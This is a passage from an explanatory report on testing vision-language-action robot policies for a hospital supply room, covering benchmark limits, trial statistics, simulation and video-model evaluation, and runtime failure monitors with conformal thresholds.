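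Changes also have to be tried together. Let *s*<sub>00</sub> be the success rate with nothing changed, *s*<sub>10</sub> and *s*<sub>01</sub> the rates with one change each, and *s*<sub>11</sub> the rate with both. If each change removed the same proportion of successes whether or not the other was present, then

*s*<sub>11</sub> = *s*<sub>10</sub>*s*<sub>01</sub> / *s*<sub>00</sub>

Suppose the robot succeeds 95% of the time in normal conditions, 80% under night lighting and 76% with packs on their sides. For packs on their sides at night, the formula predicts 64% (0.80 × 0.76 ÷ 0.95). In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the policy OpenVLA-OFT in 2,000 simulated trials for each single change and each pair of changes. Success rates for pairs were consistently lower than this kind of prediction, so the hospital should expect less than 64%.

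Trying all 24,000 combinations of product, position, lighting and people would take too long, but a schedule of 1,200 attempts can include every pair of conditions at least once, for example every product in every position and every product under every kind of lighting. At two minutes each, the attempts would take 40 hours. One attempt per pair can show the testers where to look more closely, but it does not measure how often the robot fails.

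A supplier could report very different success rates for the same robot, depending on how it defines success. In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) scored robots clearing a table on whether they followed the instruction, lifted each object and put it in the right place. One version of the robot's control policy followed the instruction for 94.6% of objects, lifted 61.0% and put 12.6% in the right place.

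Harm needs criteria separate from those for task success. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated run in which the robot dropped a milk jug short of the bin and put an orange in by mistake, but eventually finished the task, and the run counted as a success. The hospital could define harm as a wrong item in the tray, a broken ampoule, or contact with a person above the permitted force. Testers should measure contact force using a dummy hand with a force gauge.

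Nurses who have never seen the robot should type the requests, because the robot's trainers know which phrases work. When Yang and colleagues replaced their standard instructions with vague ones, the success rate of *π*<sub>0.5</sub> fell from 28.0% to 15.3%. The nurses should write as they would at the end of a shift, including any spelling mistakes. Whoever scores the attempts should not know which version of the policy was running.

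A record of how the robot failed tells the hospital what to fix:

| What the testers saw | What might help |
|---|---|
| The robot reached for the wrong product | A barcode check, or training with more varied requests |
| It chose the right product but dropped it | A different gripper, or more demonstrations with that product |
| It closed its gripper where the product used to be | Training with products that change places |
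| It hit the shelf | A wider gap between packs, or a slower approach |
| It touched the dummy hand | New limits on speed and distance, before any further trials |

### Why a high score on LIBERO is weak evidence

Suppliers and researchers often cite benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing policies. The most widely used one for VLAs is LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks in which several policies reached for remembered positions and ignored instructions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task by its instruction, surroundings, objects, starting layout and definition of success. Between training and test, standard LIBERO changes only the starting layout, and by so little that a person can hardly see the difference. A policy that has memorised a sequence of movements can therefore get nearly full marks.

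Zhou and colleagues made larger changes, and models that scored over 90% on the standard test fell to 0% under some of them. OpenVLA and *π*<sub>0</sub> failed once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and *π*<sub>0.5</sub> failed at about 0.4. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle normally stood. One model could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but it failed when given both tasks in a single instruction.

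Fei and colleagues varied seven conditions separately. The table gives the success rates of two of the ten models they tested.

| Condition changed | OpenVLA-OFT | *π*<sub>0</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Layout of objects | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Noise in the images | 76.7% | 79.4% |
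| Position of the external camera | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% |

The two models' scores differ by three percentage points on the standard LIBERO test and by 44 when the camera moves. A hospital that compared only the standard scores would miss the larger gap, which would matter as soon as someone remounted a camera.

The weaknesses also depend on the robot's equipment. The older OpenVLA relies on an external camera, and its success rate fell from 76.5% to 4.4% when the lighting changed. Models with an extra camera on the wrist performed much better. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external view, three such models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts.

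A policy that ignores its instructions can still pass a test that only rewords them. When Fei and colleagues named a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero. Testers should therefore ask for less common items as well as rephrasing the usual requests.

Developers have since improved on these results. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied recordings. Its score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 69.7% for the camera and 66.0% for the starting pose, using a model that describes movements relative to the current view. A gap remains even in recent work. *Dynin-Robotics* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.1% on LIBERO but 73.0% on LIBERO-Plus for a model not trained on the changed conditions. Once developers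 train on those conditions, LIBERO-Plus also becomes a familiar test, and a high score on it is weaker evidence of how a model will handle unseen situations.

### Unfamiliar objects in MESA

A benchmark is more informative for the hospital if it keeps some objects and tasks out of the training data. MESA, from researchers at Georgia Tech, does this in simulation. *An Evaluation Framework for Compositional, Semantic, and Spatial Generalization in Robotics* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks for a single arm and 6,833 demonstrations of 57 tasks for a pair of arms. Each test then changes only one kind of thing. The table gives success rates for two of the seven policies.

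| What is new in the test | *π*<sub>0.5</sub>, one arm | GR00T-N1.6, one arm | *π*<sub>0.5</sub>, two arms | GR00T-N1.6, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.8% | 25.0% | 68.7% | 47.0% |
| Positions, or which arm does the work | 68.6% | 23.2% | 70.5% | 46.2% |
| Another example of a familiar object | 55.4% | 22.7% | 48.1% | 36.7% |
| A combination of familiar steps | 46.7% | 15.0% | 37.5% | 22.1% |
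| A new category of object | 26.4% | 14.1% | 18.6% | 26.1% |

When Wilcox and colleagues compared matching tasks, the policies generally did worse with new positions. *π*<sub>0.5</sub> seems to do better with new positions, but that comparison is between tests that contain different tasks.

New categories of object caused the most trouble. With two arms, *π*<sub>0.5</sub> was well ahead of GR00T-N1.6 in every test except the one with unfamiliar categories, where GR00T-N1.6 did better. A hospital that chose by average score would pick *π*<sub>0.5</sub>, which might be the wrong choice for a shelf full of products the robot has never handled.

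GR00T-N1.6 followed the instruction in 55.6% of attempts with new categories but succeeded in only 26.1%. It apparently often identified what the instruction asked for but could not complete the task, so a robot using it might need practice with its grip. *π*<sub>0.5</sub> followed the instruction in only 28.7% of attempts, so its main problem was probably finding the right object. A robot using it could bring a nurse the wrong item.

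Small differences within a category also caused errors. The policies had seen a red bell pepper in training but had difficulty identifying a green one, and some took a mango instead. Hospital stock changes appearance in the same way whenever a manufacturer redesigns a box.

### RoboLab's everyday tasks

RoboLab also separates training from testing, by training on real robots and testing in simulation. Yang and colleagues took policies trained on the real robot recordings in DROID and tested them in a realistic simulator that was not used in training. The policies attempted 120 tasks ten times each, picking up and placing household objects. *π*<sub>0.5</sub> had the highest success rate at 28.0%, followed by *π*<sub>0</sub>-FAST at 15.5% and GR00T-N1.6 at 7.2%.

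On LIBERO, by contrast, *StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists 96.9% for *π*<sub>0.5</sub> and 97.0% for GR00T-N1.6. New situations explain only part of the difference. The policies in the LIBERO comparison had been trained in LIBERO's own simulator, while the policies tested in RoboLab were unfamiliar even with simulated images. Some of RoboLab's tasks are also harder. RoboLab's low scores may therefore understate how well the same policies would do on a real table, but the near-perfect LIBERO scores would mislead a buyer much more.

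Success rates also leave out partial progress. On RoboLab's complex tasks, *π*<sub>0.5</sub> succeeded in 13.5% of attempts but scored 0.44 out of 1 when Yang and colleagues gave credit for completed steps. In a supply room, a robot with similar results could leave many half-finished picks for staff to clear up.

Yang and colleagues tested which conditions mattered by varying two simple tasks with a banana and a bowl. *π*<sub>0.5</sub> succeeded at least 90% of the time under every kind of lighting they tried. It succeeded 85% of the time when they moved the external camera, but only 60% when they moved the wrist camera. Moving the objects by up to 20 centimetres made little difference, but moving them 30 centimetres reduced success to 62.5%. If a trolley knocks the hospital robot's wrist camera out of line, staff should repeat part of the test before the robot goes back to work.

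### Comparisons on real robots

Tests on real robots avoid the question of whether a simulator is realistic. On RoboArena, a crowdsourced platform, people judge policies on real robots without knowing which policy is which. Their preferences give each policy an Elo score, a type of rating best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the probability that a judge prefers policy A to policy B is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*B* − *A*)/400</sup>)

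where *A* and *B* are the two scores. Wilcox and colleagues quote 1594 for *π*<sub>0.5</sub>, 1564 for *π*<sub>0</sub>-FAST and 1449 for *π*<sub>0</sub>. Judges would therefore prefer *π*<sub>0.5</sub> to *π*<sub>0</sub>-FAST about 54% of the time, which is hardly a lead, and to *π*<sub>0</sub> about 70% of the time.

An Elo score can help a hospital choose between robots, but it doesn't show whether the better one is good enough. Two robots that both fail on most picks can still have very different scores if one fails less badly.

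RoboChallenge, a public test on real robots, also provides comparisons. Ye and colleagues report that their general model outperformed *π*<sub>0.5</sub> on it by 20%. This is a developer's claim about its own model. A buyer should also ask whether the 20% is a difference in percentage points or a relative improvement. If *π*<sub>0.5</sub> scored 50%, the new model's score would be 70% in the first case and 60% in the second.

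A hospital choosing between two robots can test both on the same shelves and compare the attempts where only one succeeded, since the others don't show which is better. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses this approach to compare policies with and without a new method on 1,506 tasks from LIBERO-Plus. In one pair, under camera changes, only the new version succeeded on 71 tasks and only the old version on nine, a difference very unlikely to be chance. In another pair, the counts were 31 and 28, a difference that could easily be chance.

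### How many trials are enough

A success rate from a small test is very uncertain. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* gives the example of a robot that succeeded in 90% of 70 attempts. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from 80.5% to 95.9%. The supply room's break-even rate of 87.5% lies inside this range, so the hospital could not tell whether the robot would save any staff time. If the robot succeeded in 90% of 1,030 attempts, the interval would narrow to 88.0%–91.8%, and its lower end would be just above break-even.

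For harm, the hospital wants to see no failures at all, and the calculation is simpler. If the robot fails with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the others, the chance of *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 attempts without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 3%. The table gives the number of attempts needed to support each success rate with 95% confidence.

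| Success rate to support | Attempts with no failure | Attempts with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

To pass such a test reliably, a robot has to fail much less often than the target success rate allows. A robot that succeeds in 99% of attempts has only about a 5% chance of getting through 299 without a failure, while one that succeeds in 99.9% has about a 74% chance.

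The number of tests has to be fixed beforehand for the same reason. A robot right at the limit has a 5% chance of a clean run by luck. If the supplier may start again after each failed test, the chance of at least one clean run in ten tests rises to 40%. The hospital should ask how many tests the supplier ran, including any it didn't publish.

The formula also assumes independent attempts, and picks from an unchanged shelf are not independent. Suppose the testers make 300 attempts, ten on each of 30 layouts, with a correlation *ρ* between attempts on the same layout. These provide roughly as much evidence as 300/(1 + 9*ρ*) independent attempts. If *ρ* is 0.5, that is about 55, enough to support a success rate of about 95% but not 99%. Rearranging the shelf between picks is tedious, but each attempt then provides much more evidence.

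A wrong delivery is serious enough that even 99.9% accuracy may be too low. At 500 picks a day, one wrong item in a thousand means one every two days. Showing that the error rate is no higher than that would take almost 3,000 attempts without an error, so the hospital would do better to add a barcode check and test the check.

Safety functions have to be more reliable still. Suppose the monitored stop, which halts the arm when someone comes too close, may fail dangerously at most once per million hours. If failures occur at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of no failure in *T* hours is e<sup>−*λT*</sup>, and the same calculation gives *T* ≈ 3/*λ*, or three million hours without a dangerous failure. One robot running day and night would need about 342 years. A hundred robots would need nearly three and a half years, and any change to the design would restart the count.

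Trials alone therefore cannot show that a safety function is reliable enough. Engineers have to argue from its design, based on the known failure rates of its parts and on whether it has duplicate circuits and automatic self-checks. They can also introduce faults on purpose, for example by unplugging the laser scanner to check that the arm stops. Trials in the room still help find mistakes in the set-up, such as a scanner mounted too high to detect a nurse crouching at the bottom shelf.

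### Why warehouse trials do not count for the hospital

A clean record supports a success rate only for the mix of situations in the test. Let *q* be the share of hospital picks that have no counterpart in the warehouse. The failure rate in the hospital is then

*f*<sub>hospital</sub> = (1 − *q*)*f*<sub>old</sub> + *qf*<sub>new</sub>

where *f*<sub>old</sub> is the failure rate on the familiar kinds of pick and *f*<sub>new</sub> the rate on the others. After 299 clean warehouse trials, the company can put *f*<sub>old</sub> at no more than 1%, but *f*<sub>new</sub> could be anything from 0 to 100%. If *q* is 30%, the overall failure rate in the hospital could be as high as 30.7%. Ten thousand more trials in the warehouse would barely change that figure.

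Even *f*<sub>old</sub> may not apply at the hospital if the mix of familiar items is different there. With the warehouse's mix, 300 trials would include only about six soft pouches, and a robot that fails on a fifth of them would get all six right about a quarter of the time. The hospital should set a separate number of trials for each important kind of item, including the rare ones where a mistake would do the most harm.

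Results from the hospital's trials may no longer apply if the policy version, gripper or camera positions change. A second hospital with the same robot could reuse the test plan, but it would have to run its own trials wherever its room, stock or staff differ. Neither hospital's trials measure what happens in situations that no tester thought of, so operating data is needed for those.

### What a simulator can replace

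Simulation lets testers try thousands of combinations without damaging stock or endangering anyone, but the results may not match those of real robots. Yang and colleagues found that RoboLab, a simulated test, ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena, which uses real robots. A random ranking of four policies would match one time in 24. Wilcox and colleagues found broadly similar agreement for MESA, although its single-arm test put two policies in the opposite order from RoboArena.

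Even a correct ranking would not give the hospital a failure rate. RoboLab also covers only rigid objects on a table, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully capture the difficulties of handling cloth, cables and bags. These are similar to the coiled catheters and bags of saline that make the supply room hard for a robot.

Some tools reconstruct a real room from photographs or video to make simulated images more realistic. Yang and colleagues say one such method takes around an hour per scene, which is slow for researchers who need hundreds of scenes. A hospital needs only one supply room, so an hour would be a small part of the time spent on the assessment. The hospital could run the 24,000 combinations in the simulator and then try the worst ones on the real shelf.

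### Testing in a learned video model

A newer method dispenses with the programmed simulator. A video model, a neural network that generates video, predicts what the robot's cameras would see after each movement. SC3-Eval, from researchers at NVIDIA, Physical Intelligence and several universities, works like this:

1. The policy receives a real starting image from each camera and outputs a series of movements.
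2. The video model generates the images that the three cameras would record during those movements.
3. The policy receives the generated images and outputs its next movements.
4. The cycle repeats for up to 20 seconds of robot time, and people score the resulting video.

Generated video can drift away from what would physically happen. A bottle might change shape, for example, or slide without anything touching it. To detect this, SC3-Eval also runs the model in reverse and estimates the movements from the generated images. If *a*<sub>*i*</sub> are the movements that the policy commanded, *â*<sub>*i*</sub> the estimates and *m* the number of movements, the average difference is

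*U* = (1/*m*) Σ ‖*a*<sub>*i*</sub> − *â*<sub>*i*</sub>‖

When *U* exceeds a set threshold, the software ends the run, because the images no longer match the robot's movements.

Tseng and colleagues trained the video model on 381 hours of robots clearing one table, then compared its videos with real runs of seven versions of a policy. The scorers did not know which videos were real. For the four versions that did the familiar task of sorting utensils and rubbish into two containers, the generated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.984, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the other three, which did a new task with the containers swapped, the correlation was 0.870.

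These correlations make the video model's predictions look better than they are. Each one combines three criteria, and the robots nearly always succeeded more often at following the instruction than at lifting an object, and more often at lifting it than at placing it. Predicting every policy's success from only the average real success rate on each criterion would already give correlations of about 0.79 and 0.74, based on the real success rates that Tseng and colleagues list. The video model clearly added information on the familiar task but much less on the new one.

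The new task was also only slightly new, with different destinations but the same table, objects and cameras. A video model never trained on catheters has no reliable basis for predicting how one uncoils, so it is likely to be least accurate where the hospital most needs a prediction.

Generating video is also slow. Each 1.6 seconds of robot movement takes about 2.3 seconds to generate on a high-end processor, so a 20-second run takes nearly half a minute. But unlike in a real test, nobody has to reset the table, and many processors can work in parallel. For now, a supplier can use the method to choose between versions of a policy on familiar work, before the hospital tests the best version on its own shelves.

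### How people read a success rate

The person who approves the robot may have no training in robotics. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied how such people interpret test results. They recruited 112 people online and showed them real results from 16 robot tasks, along with videos of successes and failures. Another 14 people watched a robot put soup cans on a shelf.

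The participants mostly read success rates as the researchers intended, trusting the robot more when the rate was higher. They had more trouble predicting whether a particular attempt would succeed. Those who saw an estimated success rate for the task predicted the outcome correctly 61.9% of the time, while always predicting success would have been correct about 66% of the time, the average success rate. This comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure.

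Some participants may also have been too confident. When they were most certain that the robot would succeed, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%. At 500 picks a day, that would mean about 120 failures a day. A hospital manager can avoid this mistake by converting every percentage into failures per day before deciding whether it is high enough.

Nineteen online participants said that the usefulness of earlier results depended on how similar the tasks were. This is sound, but a supplier's brochure seldom gives enough detail to judge the similarity. Along with the success rate, the hospital should ask for the number of attempts, the objects, the room and the wording of the instructions.

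It should also ask for descriptions of the failures. In the online study, 71% of participants found descriptions of real failures on similar tasks useful. Sheidlower and colleagues recommend that developers routinely publish the most common failures and the worst ones. One person watching the soup cans wanted to know whether a failure would "damage anything or anyone".

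## Detecting unfamiliar situations during operation

However carefully the hospital tests the robot, it will eventually encounter a situation in the supply room that no tester tried. A runtime monitor is software that checks a robot's situation and behaviour while it works, and raises an alarm when the situation looks unfamiliar or failure looks likely. The alarm may stop the robot or call a nurse. A monitor is only useful if it catches most failures in time to act on them, without constantly interrupting picks that would have succeeded.

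### What a monitor can measure

The most direct way to detect an unfamiliar situation is to measure its distance from earlier ones. Monitors usually do this by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that the policy's network computes from each camera image. Comparing the raw images would work badly, because a shadow can change thousands of pixels without affecting the pick. If the embedding of a sagging saline bag is far from every embedding on record, the monitor gives the bag a high novelty score.

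Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, describe a monitor called FIPER that measures novelty with two small networks. Engineers fill one network, *g*, with random numbers and never change it. They train the other, *f*, to reproduce the output of *g* for observations *o* from successful runs. The novelty score is

*s*(*o*) = ‖*f*(*o*) − *g*(*o*)‖

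*f* has learned to match *g* only on the kinds of observation in those runs, so the difference between *f* and *g* tends to grow when *o* is unlike the observations in those runs.

Another signal is disagreement between several models. If engineers train five policies on the same examples from different random starting points, the policies tend to agree where the examples determine the answer and differ elsewhere. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, point out that this method requires training several models, and that uncertainty estimates can themselves get worse when conditions change.

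A substitute that needs less computation is to draw several plans from one policy and see how much they differ, but this still slows the robot down. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that drawing ten plans instead of one made *π*<sub>0</sub> take 1.52 times as long and *π*<sub>0</sub>-FAST 2.21 times as long.

Plans can also differ for harmless reasons. If two identical packs stand side by side, half the plans may go to the left one and half to the right. The two groups of plans are far apart, but a plan from either group would work. FIPER therefore sorts the planned positions into bins and calculates their entropy, −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of plans in bin *i*. Plans split evenly between two bins have an entropy of 1, however far apart the bins are. Plans scattered evenly over eight bins have an entropy of 3,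 which suggests that the policy has no clear plan.

A monitor can also compare successive plans. Suppose the policy plans ten movements, the robot makes the first five, and the policy then plans ten more. The second half of the old plan and the first half of the new one cover the same moments, so a large difference between them may signal trouble. But a plan may also change for a good reason, such as a nurse moving the tray.

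The last kind of signal comes from inside the policy. When Gu and colleagues plotted the internal numbers of *π*<sub>0</sub>-FAST during simulated tasks, the numbers from failed runs clustered in one region, even across different tasks. In one run, the numbers moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot. Their monitor, SAFE, is a small network that learns to turn these numbers into a failure score, taking less than a millisecond per step. It needs both failed and successful runs to learn from, which a hospital could collect in trials with dummy packs.

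Gu and colleagues compared these signals on simulated tasks that were new to the monitors. The table shows average results from the three tests that included all four methods. A ranking is correct when a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Signal | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| Distance from embeddings of earlier runs | 75% |
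| Differences between ten plans from one policy | 73% |
| Inconsistency between successive plans | 74% |
| Internal signals (SAFE) | 80% |

SAFE performed slightly better than the other methods overall, but some of them did better in individual tests. The best choice may therefore depend on the policy.

Engineers could instead give the video to a separate AI model and ask whether the task is going well. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this and found that the model was less accurate than the paper's own monitor and took 2.3 seconds per judgement, compared with a thousandth of a second. A robot making ten movements a second would make 23 before the answer arrived.

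### New situations and coming failures

A situation can look new without leading to a failure, and a failure can begin in a situation that looks entirely familiar. The supply room could produce every combination:

| | The pick succeeds | The pick fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The situation looks familiar** | The usual carton stands in its usual place | The usual carton slips because the gripper pads have worn smooth |
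| **The situation looks new** | The carton has a new colour, but the policy handles it anyway | A coiled catheter catches on the shelf |

Robot policies often fail in tests even when conditions are familiar. OpenVLA failed in 43 of Mahato and Ren's 100 simulated runs with unaltered images. When they changed the colours of the images, it did not fail once in 100 runs. This second result needs checking, because changing the colours is unlikely to raise a policy's success rate from 57% to 100%. If it holds, it is a clear example of unfamiliar input that does no harm.

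A monitor that measures only novelty will raise a false alarm whenever the robot copes with something new. Römer and colleagues tested one such monitor on a mixture of familiar and altered conditions, and it flagged 76% of the successful runs. FIPER raises an alarm only if, over a short period, the situation looks new and the planned movements are scattered. In one setting, this rule caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successes. With the same kind of threshold, raising an alarm when either signal was present caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes.

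The stricter rule can also miss failures. A policy that reaches for an object's old position may do so with a clear and consistent plan, in a room that looks familiar, so both of FIPER's signals may stay low. They may also stay low for a look-alike bag of saline, so the hospital would still need its barcode check.

These monitors also predict only task failure, not injury, so the robot's safety functions have to work whether or not an alarm sounds.

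### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Each of these signals produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it may go before the alarm sounds. The usual method is conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from a sample of successful runs:

1. The hospital collects 99 successful runs under normal working conditions.
2. For each run, the software records the highest score that the monitor gave at any moment.
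3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 95th smallest as the threshold.
4. In later runs, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

At most 5% of further successful runs from the same conditions should then raise a false alarm. To see why, add one more successful run to the 99. If it comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five. In general, with *n* runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of *α*, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where

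*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The method works for any score, good or bad, because it uses only the ranking.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the hospital might have collected. With one particular set, the long-run rate will usually be between 2% and 10%. Smaller sets also limit how strict the hospital can be. With ten runs, the lowest false-alarm rate it can set is one in 11, or about 9%, using the highest score as the threshold. Römer and colleagues had ten successful runs for each of their real-robot tasks.

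Using the highest score from a whole run matters because a pick has hundreds of steps, and each is another chance for a false alarm. Mahato and Ren set their threshold from individual steps instead, at a score that 95% of steps did not exceed. Their best monitor then started an average of 3.32 warnings per run, even with unaltered images. Some of those warnings may have been right, since OpenVLA often fails with such images too.

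Scores also rise and fall during a normal pick, so a fixed threshold may be too strict during the grasp and too lenient on the way to the shelf. Park and colleagues use a threshold that changes with time *t*:

*ζ*<sub>*t*</sub> = *μ*<sub>*t*</sub> + *hσ*<sub>*t*</sub>

The average score *μ*<sub>*t*</sub> and its typical spread *σ*<sub>*t*</sub> are calculated from one part of the successful runs. The other part is used to choose *h* so that the desired share of runs stays below the threshold from start to finish.

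None of this ensures that the monitor will catch failures. A program that raised alarms at random in 5% of runs would satisfy the guarantee but be useless. The hospital has to measure the detection rate separately, on runs that fail.

### Why the guarantee lapses in a new setting

The argument about the 100 places depends on the new run coming from the same conditions as the other 99. Suppose the supplier set the threshold in the warehouse, where each successful run's highest score follows a bell curve and 5% of these scores exceed the threshold. If different shelves and lighting in the hospital raise every score by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 26%. If they raise every score by two, it reaches 64%. A change could also lower the scores of failing runs, and the monitor would then miss more failures without any outward sign.

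The guarantee is therefore most dependable in the warehouse, where the robot least needs a monitor. When Gu and colleagues set SAFE's thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to new ones, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level in two of five tests and exceeded it in the other three. Römer and colleagues chose false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but FIPER flagged 13% of successful runs with one kind of conformal threshold and 16% with another. Their tests included deliberately changed objects and starting positions.

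The hospital can restore the guarantee for its own room by setting the threshold using picks made there. At 500 picks a day, the robot would make 99 successful picks in about five hours, but it would be better to spread them over several days and nights to include every shift and kind of lighting. Someone would have to supervise the robot in the meantime, and the guarantee would lapse again if the stock changed much.

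Another option is to prepare the monitor for changes. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) retrained SAFE and reset its thresholds using runs with added clutter, distracting objects, new objects and reworded instructions. This improved detection in simulation and on a real arm. In simulation, altering the scene and the wording together worked better than altering either alone. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not restore the formal guarantee and that the monitor may still do worse under changes they left out.

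### How well the monitors performed

The five studies tested different robots on different tasks and report different measures, so their results do not form a ranking.

| Study | Robots and tasks | What was new in the tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | A Franka arm with *π*<sub>0</sub>-FAST on 13 tasks, and simulations | Tasks held back from training | At most 64% correct rankings on new real tasks |
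| Römer and colleagues | Three simulated tasks and two on real robots | Sizes of objects, positions, and the way a rope bends | 91% of failures caught, 35% of successes flagged |
| Park and colleagues | An xArm 6 with *π*<sub>0.5</sub> on two groups of tasks, and simulations | Tasks held back from training | Balanced accuracy of 91% and 97% on new real tasks |
| Mahato and Ren | OpenVLA on five simulated tasks | A black rectangle over part of the image, or a shifted image | 97% correct rankings of moments with the rectangle, 69% with the shift |
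| Rajaprakash and colleagues | A Franka arm with *π*<sub>0</sub> and *π*<sub>0</sub>-FAST, and simulations | Clutter, new objects and tasks, lighting | Better than SAFE with both policies |

SAFE scored 78% on average for new tasks in simulation but at most 64% on the real arm, which is discouraging. Gu and colleagues suggest the score fell because the real tasks were more varied, so the failures had less in common. Those tasks ranged from pressing a button to unfolding a cloth, which is probably closer to the variety of a supply room than most simulated tests are.

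Hide-and-Seek, a monitor from Park and colleagues, did much better on a real arm. Like SAFE, it uses internal signals. Most of a failed run looks normal until something goes wrong, so treating every moment as part of the failure gives the network many misleading examples. Hide-and-Seek instead learns to score the most suspicious moment of a failed run above the most suspicious moment of a successful one. On new tasks with cubes, its balanced accuracy was 91%, against 80% for the better version of SAFE. On new kitchen tasks, the figures were 97% and 88%.

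Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left unflagged. Neither share can exceed 100%, so a balanced accuracy of 97% means the monitor flagged at most about 6% of successes. For the cube tasks, it flagged at most about 17%. These results are encouraging, but they come from one robot arm in the researchers' own set-up. On new tasks in one of the simulated tests, the same method reached a balanced accuracy of only 71%.

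The 97% in Mahato and Ren's study is a weaker result than it looks. Their monitor had learned from runs with the same tasks, starting positions and black rectangle as the test runs. The figure measures how well it distinguished moments shortly before a failure from other moments in failed runs. When the researchers shifted the image instead of using the rectangle, the figure fell to 69%.

Rajaprakash and colleagues report the SAFECAST results as F1, a score that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right. F1 can also mislead, because raising an alarm on every run scores well when failures are common. For *π*<sub>0</sub> on the real arm, more than half of the runs failed, and constant alarms would have scored 0.73, compared with 0.41 for SAFE and 0.54 for SAFECAST. For *π*<sub>0</sub>-FAST, SAFECAST scored 0.81, slightly better than constant alarms at 0.77.

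A buyer should also ask whether the failed runs in a test lasted longer than the successful ones. Many simulators end a run as soon as the robot succeeds but let a failing run continue to the time limit. A program that only counted seconds would then seem to detect failures perfectly. Gu and colleagues cut the simulated runs of each task to the same length to prevent this. Römer and colleagues found that much of the apparent accuracy of monitors that add up their scores over the whole run comes from this difference in length.

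### How much warning the alarms give

An earlier alarm usually costs accuracy. FIPER's results show the exchange, with alarm times as a share of the longest permitted run.

| Rule | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, varying threshold without the guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals, varying conformal threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
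| Both signals, fixed conformal threshold | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either signal, fixed conformal threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

If a pick may take up to 50 seconds, an alarm at 30% of that limit comes after 15 seconds, which is too late if the robot dropped the pack after 12. Judging whether an alarm is early enough requires the time between the alarm and the harm, which these averages don't give.

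The other studies suggest that this interval is often short. On the real Franka arm, Gu and colleagues show one alarm that came after the robot had frozen and another that came after the object had slipped from the gripper. Park and colleagues used an AI model to mark when each simulated failure began, and compared this with when their monitor's score rose most sharply. On average, the two times differed by less than 2% of the run's length, or under a second in a 50-second pick. The monitor seems to detect a failure as it begins. This may be early enough to stop the robot from pushing a jammed pack further into the shelf, but is probably too late to save a glass ampoule that is already falling.

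Mahato and Ren trained their monitor to recognise the last steps before a failure, which should give the most useful warning. But they identified the moment of failure with automatic rules that nobody had checked, such as a lack of progress over 25 steps. A timeout could come long after recovery had become impossible. They conclude that their results do not establish a usable warning time.

### False alarms at 500 picks a day

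Even an accurate monitor can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Let *f* be the share of picks that would fail, *d* the share of those failures that the monitor catches, and *a* the share of good picks that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are right is

*df* / (*df* + *a*(1 − *f*))

Suppose the hospital's monitor catches 90% of failures and flags 5% of good picks. The table shows what would happen on an average day with 500 picks.

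| Picks that would fail | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 5 | 22.5 | 67% |
| 8.6% (the supply room) | 38.7 | 4.3 | 22.9 | 63% |
| 1.4% (the warehouse) | 6.3 | 0.7 | 24.7 | 20% |
| 1% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 24.8 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 25 | 2% |

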